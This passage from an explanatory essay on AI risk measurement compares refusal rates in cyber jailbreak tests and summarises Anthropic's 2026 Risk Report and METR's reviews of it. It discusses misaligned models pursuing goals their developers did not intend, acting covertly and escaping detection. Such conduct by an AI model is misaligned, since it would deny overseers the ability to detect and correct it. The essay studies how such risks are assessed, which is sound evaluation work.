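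Success rates can also help when the procedure is fixed and named. In *path to astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is good evidence of improvement on those tests, and a developer could rerun them to check whether a later version got worse. It does not mean that a determined attacker would fail 91.5% of the time, because they would look for requests like the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

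Kaur notes that the same model's harm rate can change with the elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method. An upper limit on that rate is therefore much more useful if the testers describe all four.

### A judgement of low risk without a rate

Some risks are too rare or too varied to count. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It concludes that this risk is low, based on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. The evidence for the latter claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an assessment of the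 models' behaviour. A count of failed attempts could support one part of this argument but could not establish its conclusion.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

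A judgement like this has no known coverage, because nobody knows how often such arguments reach the wrong conclusion. But it can account for dangers that no feasible test would produce, and readers can examine each claim separately.

It can also go out of date quickly. If limited capability is the main reason to think a model is safe, the argument gets weaker as models improve. A few weeks later, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research.
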